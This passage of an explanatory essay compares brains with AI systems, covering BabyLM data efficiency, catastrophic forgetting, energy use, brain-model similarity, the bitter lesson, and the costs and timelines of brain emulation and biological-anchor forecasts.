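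In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category. One of its main tests contains 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%. The models do much worse on some rarer constructions. For example, to turn "The boy who is sleeping can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" rather than "is", even though "is" comes first. Small models trained on up to 50 million words do little better than chance on such questions.

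The word limit makes the models look more efficient than they are, because many are trained on the same text up to ten times. On the other hand, children also see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak.

Imitating a child's experience has helped surprisingly little:

- Putting simple sentences before complicated ones gives no consistent improvement.
- Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same grammar score as models trained on Wikipedia.
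- In the 2025 challenge, the only model entered in the text-and-image category did worse than the organisers' own examples.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the most effective entries changed the network's design or its training task. One successful model learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words, and another trains more on words that are hard to predict. On the grammar test, some of the small models matched a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion adjustable weights, but they scored well below people on tests of understanding. Large models therefore seem to use most of their extra data to learn things other than basic grammar.

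Bazin and colleagues infer that children and language models learn in different ways, but they do not conclude that grammar must be innate, since a different general-purpose learner might succeed. *BabyLM Turns 4* (2026) extends the challenge beyond English, and NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) addresses the same gap between children and models in systems that learn from more than text.

Needing more data than a child limits what an AI can do only where data are scarce. English text is plentiful, but there may be few records of how one small company works or how much force a robot should use on a ripe peach. Even a model that needed enormous amounts of data in its initial training may learn quickly afterwards, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

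### Learning without forgetting

Training a network on a second task can change the weights that the first task depends on. The network may then lose the first skill almost completely, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Language models normally avoid this because their weights stay fixed while people use them. But this also means that, like an emulation with fixed synapses, they cannot store what they learn during use in the network itself.

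Fellous and colleagues report that attempts to make language models learn continually have damaged what they learned in their original training. But people add new memories every day and consolidate them during sleep with little harm to older ones.

One remedy did come from neuroscience. When mice learn a task, some of the tiny bumps on their dendrites that receive signals grow larger and stay that way for months. If experimenters reverse the growth, the mice forget the task. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere imitated this protection in a method called elastic weight consolidation. After a network has learned task A, they train it on task B by minimising

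L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2)·Σᵢ Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_B is the error on the new task, θᵢ is one of the network's weights, and θᵢ* is its value after task A. Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters to task A, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old skill. Each weight behaves as if a spring held it near its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. The method reduces forgetting, but a network that learns many tasks can run out of weights that are free to change.

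Developers of language models mostly work around the problem. An agent can write notes in files and read them the next day, or search a company's documents. From time to time the developer trains an improved model, often mixing old material with new so that the model keeps its earlier skills. This mixing resembles replay, but the notes don't change the model the way learning changes a brain.

It is unclear whether notes are enough. They work well for facts, such as a customer's address, but people also get better at a job in ways they could not write down. Fellous and colleagues propose a signal, modelled on neuromodulation, that would control when and what a network learns. They would combine it with both fast-changing and slow-changing connections. This kind of learning is the most promising area for the brain-inspired position, because animals clearly can do it, language models cannot,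 and neuroscientists have some idea of how it works. But a better way of using notes, or a new training method with no biological counterpart, might also give language models this ability.

### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Over its first 20 years it uses

20 watts × 175,000 hours ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours.

Zador and colleagues report that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, nearly 300 times as much. Leading models since then have needed far more computation.

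The energy comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because twenty years of energy produces one educated brain, whereas a company can copy a trained model to serve millions of people. A trained model can also use fairly little energy per request, although long tasks for AI agents take much more. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about 43 seconds.

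Brains save energy partly because most of their neurons are inactive at any moment and because they store and process information in the same place. Since the 1980s, engineers have built "neuromorphic" chips that imitate these features. Some use far less energy than ordinary chips on suitable tasks, but the leading language models do not run on them. Those models have become more efficient mainly through better conventional chips, less precise arithmetic and designs that use only part of the network for each word. The last of these resembles the brain's sparse activity, though engineers adopted it mainly to save computation.

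Energy use also says little about what intelligence requires. A machine that needs a power station can still give the right answer.

### When networks come to resemble brains

Engineers might not need to imitate the brain if training leads networks to similar solutions anyway. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared artificial networks with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. The better a network was at recognising objects, the better its internal activity predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons, even though the researchers had not trained it on neural recordings.

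Researchers have found similar matches for language. They record brain activity while people read or listen, give a language model the same text, and fit a formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's internal activity. They then test the formula on new text. Language models also help predict how long people look at each word, because people tend to look longer at words to which the model gives a low probability. Some researchers conclude that the brain, too, constantly predicts the next word.

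Different AI models also come to represent things in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they checked which other items a model represented as most similar. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models, although developers had trained them separately. Huh's team suggests that models are converging on a shared representation of reality, but the best agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

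Critics doubt that such matches show much about how brains work. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that a network can predict neural activity while relying on different features of a picture than the brain does. For example, many networks recognise objects largely by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Jenelle Feather and colleagues made images and sounds that produced almost the same activity in a network as natural ones did, but people usually could not recognise the artificial versions.

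The method of testing can also exaggerate a match. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart look alike, so if researchers assign moments at random to fitting and testing, nearly every test moment has a close neighbour in the data used for fitting. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed in 2024 that, with this kind of random split, a simple model based only on which moments were close together could beat a language model. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing on whole passages left out of the fitting.

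Even when a network genuinely matches the brain, the match doesn't show that the network learned the same way. The BabyLM results suggest that children and language models can gain similar knowledge of grammar in different ways. If training on a task reliably produces the brain's solution, that is evidence that the solution is good, but it also means that engineers can reach it without studying the brain.

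### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in the brain's principles is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Bakshi summarises its message as the view that computation has driven progress more reliably than assumptions designed by hand. Sutton drew it from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision:

1. Researchers build their understanding of how people think into a program, and it improves at first.
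2. Computers become much cheaper.
3. General methods, such as search and learning, make better use of the extra computing power.
4. Programs based on those methods overtake the ones with more human knowledge built in.

Computer vision is a good test because convolution is a built-in assumption borrowed from the brain. In 2020 Google researchers compared convolutional networks with transformers, which have to learn much more about the layout of images from data. The convolutional networks did better when trained on about 1.3 million images, but the transformers did better with 300 million.

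The result partly supports both Sutton and Zador. Innate structure can make up for a lack of data, but its advantage may disappear when data are plentiful. That would explain why language models work without much brain-like structure. Such structure is probably more likely to help robots, because their experience is slow and expensive to collect.

Sutton's lesson still allows AI researchers to borrow ideas from how animals learn. He helped found reinforcement learning, which grew partly out of research on animal learning. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticised language models for imitating people instead of learning from the results of their own actions, and said that a truly intelligent system would keep learning as it worked. He agrees with many neuroscientists that current AI lacks continual learning, but he would let the machine learn most of the structure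 that Zador wants engineers to build in.

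## If one of these requirements held, what would it cost and how long would it take?

If intelligence requires one of the brain's principles, such as learning that never stops, engineers would have to invent a way to make AI work on that principle. This could be fairly cheap, because it takes research rather than a brain scan or a giant computer. But nobody can predict how long it would take, because it depends on when someone has the right idea.

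The cost of a brain copy, a body or a detailed physical simulation is easier to estimate, because one can count the microscopes, robots and chips needed.

### Mapping a human brain

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron at 2025 prices, while recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that the price must fall to about one cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost a billion dollars.

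Most of the money goes on proofreading. Software that traces neurons from one image to the next sometimes breaks a neuron in two or joins two together, and people have to correct these mistakes. Proofreading a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Two years later Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, a program that lets people proofread about 84 times as much tissue per hour. Schons now estimates in his guide that the first mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million in total if proofreading becomes almost automatic.

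Even an 84-fold improvement would not be enough for a human brain. Experts who corrected neurons in the largest human sample spent more than 3.5 hours on each:

- at that speed: 86×10^9 neurons × 3.5 hours ≈ 3×10^11 hours, or 150 million working years;
- 84 times faster: about 1.8 million working years.

Mapping a human brain therefore requires software that hardly ever needs correction. The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to avoid such corrections by giving each neuron a "barcode", a distinctive combination of proteins that lets software match separated pieces of the same cell. It has tested the method on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Engineered viruses deliver the barcodes to living cells, and the most promising virus that can travel through the blood reaches only 5–20% of them. To use barcodes on a human brain, doctors would have to infect it while the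 person was still alive.

Scanning is also a very large job. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that 20 of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume:

- mouse: 20 microscopes × 4 years = 80 microscope-years;
- human: 80 × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years.

Finishing in ten years would take about 19,000 microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues quote 30,000, which is reasonably close given that the lower number assumes every microscope runs at the top of its realistic speed range. Each microscope costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, so 30,000 would cost $15 billion to $300 billion, and maintenance could double that within a few years.

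Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. Researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells and enlarges it until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. One team imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain this way in 6.5 hours. At that rate a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years, but another light microscope already collects data 56 times faster and costs $175,000 to $250,000. If somebody combined its speed with the first team's resolution, 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, and the instruments would cost about $3 billion to $4 billion. Nobody has done this yet, and the faster microscope's pictures are still too coarse to follow the thinnest fibres.

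The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes, or a billion terabytes). Software can already compress such images 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, which would leave 16 to 22 exabytes. The largest commercial data centres hold several exabytes each, so storage would be expensive but would not prevent the project.

### Running the copy

The five-compartment model of the human brain needs about 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s, or about 3.2×10^17 with event-driven methods. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 6.7×10^13 operations per second of the kind this model needs, and it holds 80 gigabytes of memory:

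- arithmetic, updating every synapse: 1.4×10^19 ÷ 6.7×10^13 ≈ 210,000 chips;
- arithmetic, event-driven: 3.2×10^17 ÷ 6.7×10^13 ≈ 4,800 chips;
- memory: 2.7×10^15 bytes ÷ 8×10^10 bytes ≈ 34,000 chips.

With event-driven methods, memory determines how many chips are needed. Engineers might reduce the number to about 10,000 H100s by storing values at lower precision and deleting the weakest synapses. But simulating long-term plasticity requires storing extra values for each synapse, which could bring the total back up to around 40,000. Schons's figure of 20,000 chips is in the same range, although his model has simpler neurons. Newer chips with 288 gigabytes of memory would reduce the original 34,000 to about 9,400.

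If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 34,000 of them cost $68,000 an hour, about 340 times as much as a professional who charges $200 an hour. The emulation could not make up the difference by thinking faster. Updating the neurons alone would use about an eighth of the chips' arithmetic capacity at normal speed, so the emulation could reach at most seven or eight times human speed, even if the chips exchanged spikes instantly.

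### Dates for a fly, a mouse and a human

An emulation needs the rules by which synapses change, as well as a map and a computer. Schons budgets about $100 million for a faithful emulation of an insect brain. The largest items are $50 million to map about 50 brains and $25 million to record their activity beforehand. He expects that the growth and pruning of connections and the interactions between neuromodulators will need further experiments, but he does not estimate their cost, so the budget leaves out much of the work on plasticity. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* gives a somewhat higher figure, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

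In Schons's optimistic forecast, emulating a fly or young zebrafish would take three to eight years, a mouse would follow in the mid-2030s for about $1 billion, and a human in the late 2040s for tens of billions. His cautious forecast adds 10 to 20 years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which puts human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He also thinks the costs could easily be ten times higher. At current prices, he expects the first human connectome alone to cost about $100 billion, so his optimistic total depends on scanning becoming much cheaper.

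These dates are for a generic human brain, because researchers would probably have to combine data from many individuals. Schons considers a copy that preserves one person's memories and personality even more speculative and gives no date for it. The Allen Institute also expects human emulation in "a few decades", but it relies on the report that Schons led and one of the institute's scientists helped write, so its estimate is not independent.

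In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom expected human emulation before the middle of the century if electrical models of neurons are detailed enough, with simple mammals one or two decades earlier. Schons's optimistic dates are almost the same. Mapping has become far cheaper, but computing has fallen behind the roadmap's schedule. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that by 2019 a $1 million computer might run a spiking network the size of a human brain, which they thought would take 10^18 FLOP/s. A million dollars buys about 30 H100s, which together provide about 2×10^15 FLOP/s, or 1/500 of that requirement.

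More money could bring the dates forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and fewer than 5,000 even counting related fields. A large programme could buy microscopes and automate laboratories, but it could not guarantee that researchers would discover a learning rule that is still unknown.

### Giving a machine a body

If a machine needs experience of sensing and acting, the cost depends on how efficiently it learns. By age 20, a person has been awake for about 117,000 hours. A robot that works around the clock would need about 13 years to collect that much experience, but 1,000 robots that share one network could collect it in five days.

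Current networks learn much less from each hour than children do. For language the gap can be 200,000-fold, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for physical skills. Assuming that a robot costs $30,000 a year to own and maintain, the totals are:

- as efficient as a person: 13 robot-years, or about $400,000;
- 1,000 times less efficient: 13,000 robot-years, or about $400 million;
- 200,000 times less efficient: 2.7 million robot-years, or about $80 billion.

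If people had to be paid $20 an hour to guide the robots by remote control, each total would be about seven times higher. The most expensive case would then cost over $500 billion, which is more than most estimates for a human brain emulation.

Simulators can greatly reduce the time and money this takes, because they run faster than real time and in many copies at once. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block using about 100 years of simulated practice, run in 50 hours. OpenAI varied the simulated friction, weights and sizes so that the hand would also cope with a real block. In 2021 a team from ETH Zurich and Nvidia trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes by simulating thousands of copies, and the result worked on a real robot.

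Simulated practice works better for some tasks than others. OpenAI's hand later practised with a Rubik's Cube for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, but it solved the hardest scrambles in only 20% of attempts. Cloth, liquids and soft food are also harder to simulate than a foot on firm ground. Videos of people can provide examples of such tasks cheaply, but they don't record how hard a hand presses, so robots would still need some practice with real objects.

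A robot fleet needs no new scanning technology, and companies already make suitable robots. If this requirement held, it would probably delay human-level AI by years rather than decades. The delay would be longer for skills whose results take months to appear, such as growing crops, because adding robots doesn't shorten a growing season.

### Simulating every molecule

Simulating every molecule in a brain would take far more computing power than a less detailed simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a $1 million computer could reach the necessary 10^43 FLOP/s by 2111 if computing kept getting cheaper at its historical rate. Computing has already fallen behind that schedule, and energy may be a more basic obstacle.

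In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases information. At room temperature the minimum is about 3×10^-21 joules per bit. If each operation erased only one bit, one simulated second would require

10^43 operations × 3×10^-21 joules ≈ 3×10^22 joules,

which is about as much energy as the whole world uses in 50 years. Real chips use far more than the minimum. A computer that never erased information could in principle avoid Landauer's limit, but nobody has built one that does useful work on a large scale.

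The simulation would also need starting data that no existing or planned scanner can collect. Any forecast would have to assume at least two inventions that nobody knows how to make, so a date would be meaningless. The outlook is better if the simulation only has to track the concentrations of chemicals in each part of a neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a $1 million computer could do that by 2044, though this now looks too early as well.

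| Requirement | Cost | Bottleneck | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A principle of the brain, such as continual learning | Ordinary AI research | Finding a method that works | Unpredictable, possibly soon |
| Sensing and acting through a body | Under $1 million to over $500 billion, depending on how efficiently robots learn | Practice with real objects, accurate simulators | Probably a delay of years |
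| An emulation of a generic human brain | Tens to hundreds of billions of dollars | Learning rules, proofreading, scanning | Late 2040s to late 2090s (Schons) |
| A copy of a particular person | Unknown | Recovering one brain's memories and traits | Later than a generic brain |
| A simulation of every molecule | More energy than the world can supply | Energy, starting data | None |

### The brain as a yardstick

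Some forecasters use the brain only to estimate how much computing AI might need, without assuming that AI must work like a brain. The best-known example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. "TAI" is transformative AI, which would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's method had three steps:

1. Use a quantity from biology, called an anchor, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system.
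2. Forecast how quickly chips will get cheaper, training methods will improve and companies will increase their spending.
3. Find the year in which somebody could afford the training.

The lowest anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. The highest is the computation that all animals' nervous systems have performed over about a billion years of evolution, most of it in tiny worm-like creatures:

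- lifetime: 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP;
- evolution: 10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds ≈ 10^41 FLOP.

The evolution anchor is meant as a cautious upper estimate, since evolution did produce human intelligence by trial and error. It could still be too low, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings and because intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. Cotra gave it a weight of 10% and the lifetime anchor 5%. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, which are based on how much training a network about as powerful as the brain would need. Her combined forecast was a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

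Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of AI, objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that evolution, brains and AI training use computation so differently that the amount one needs gives almost no information about the others. He compared the method to predicting that human-level AI will arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because a brain runs on 20 watts. He also pointed out that earlier forecasts of this kind tended to put human-level AI about 30 years away, no matter when people made them, and he thought 2050 was too late. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the anchors were more useful for setting rough limits than for picking a year.

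Events since then mostly support Yudkowsky. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, used about 2.5×10^24 FLOP in training, more than the lifetime anchor, but it could not do an adult's work. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Even if the leading models of late 2026 used 100 times as much, the evolution anchor would still be about two trillion times larger. Yet such models now do original mathematics and long software projects, so the evolution anchor was a very poor guide to how much computation those abilities would require.

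Cotra was right that more computation would make AI much more capable, and in 2022 she brought her median forecast forward to 2040. AI has not yet transformed the economy on the scale she described, so her forecast could still be roughly right.

### Which would arrive first?

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case that emulations would arrive before AI built from scratch. Like Sandberg and Bostrom, he argued that engineers could run a human mind without understanding how it thinks, once they had good enough scanners, computers and models of cells. He expected emulations within roughly a century.

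He thought AI built from scratch would take longer. He asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and they typically answered 5–10%, with no sign of acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

The second half of Hanson's argument has failed. His estimate depended on researchers being able to judge how far they had to go and on progress staying steady, but within ten years language models had overtaken people at many of the tasks in question. No one has yet produced a validated emulation of a worm. AI built from scratch is so far ahead at cognitive work that emulation is very unlikely to overtake it.

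The emulations in Hanson's book also have to be cheap enough to replace human workers. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, the cost of an emulation would fall from $68,000 an hour to $200 in about 21 years. The drop would probably take longer, since memory improves more slowly than arithmetic. AI would also get cheaper over the same period.

AI might then make emulation arrive sooner. It has already made tracing neurons much faster, and it could help design experiments and fit models to recordings. But in *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons doubts that it would speed up the whole process as much, because many steps involve handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions. A typical expansion protocol takes four to five days from fixing the tissue to imaging it. More laboratories can process more tissue in parallel, but some tests can't be shortened. Researchers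 need records of living mice over six months to check whether an emulated mouse develops normally over that period. Schons published his forecasts before AI's mathematical results of late 2026, so he may have underestimated how much AI could help with the steps that depend on ideas.

### Would emulation make the transition safer?

Some people want to speed up emulation because they think it would be a safer route to very powerful machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discussed three possible advantages: people already have some idea of how human minds behave, an emulation would begin with human motives, and progress might be slow enough for society to adapt. Supporters also suggest copying trustworthy researchers and having the copies work on the safety of other AI.

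Bostrom was not convinced that these advantages justify speeding up the research. Engineers might use what they learned about the brain to build brain-inspired AI before anyone had a complete emulation. Such a system could be powerful without having human motives or being well understood. Even if emulations came first, people would probably later build more capable AI from scratch, so society would have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one.

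Steven Byrnes is more optimistic about mapping part of the brain. He thinks a connectome of the regions behind innate drives could help engineers understand where kindness and other social motives come from, and perhaps build similar motives into AI. Such a map would be useful long before anyone could emulate a whole brain.

A copy of a trustworthy person might not be trustworthy. Drugs, illness and lack of sleep can change someone's judgement without changing most of their synapses, and small mistakes in an emulation's chemistry or learning rules might do the same. The copy would also be in circumstances that no human has experienced.

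The biggest problem is timing. On Schons's optimistic dates, a generic human emulation is more than 20 years away. The proposal to copy trusted researchers would take longer, because it requires emulating particular people. Emulations could therefore help with the arrival of powerful AI only if governments or companies held AI back for decades, or if AI itself made emulation possible very quickly. Schons became interested in the field partly because he hoped that AI based on human brains would share human values, but he writes that he is now less certain of this, given how fast AI is developing.
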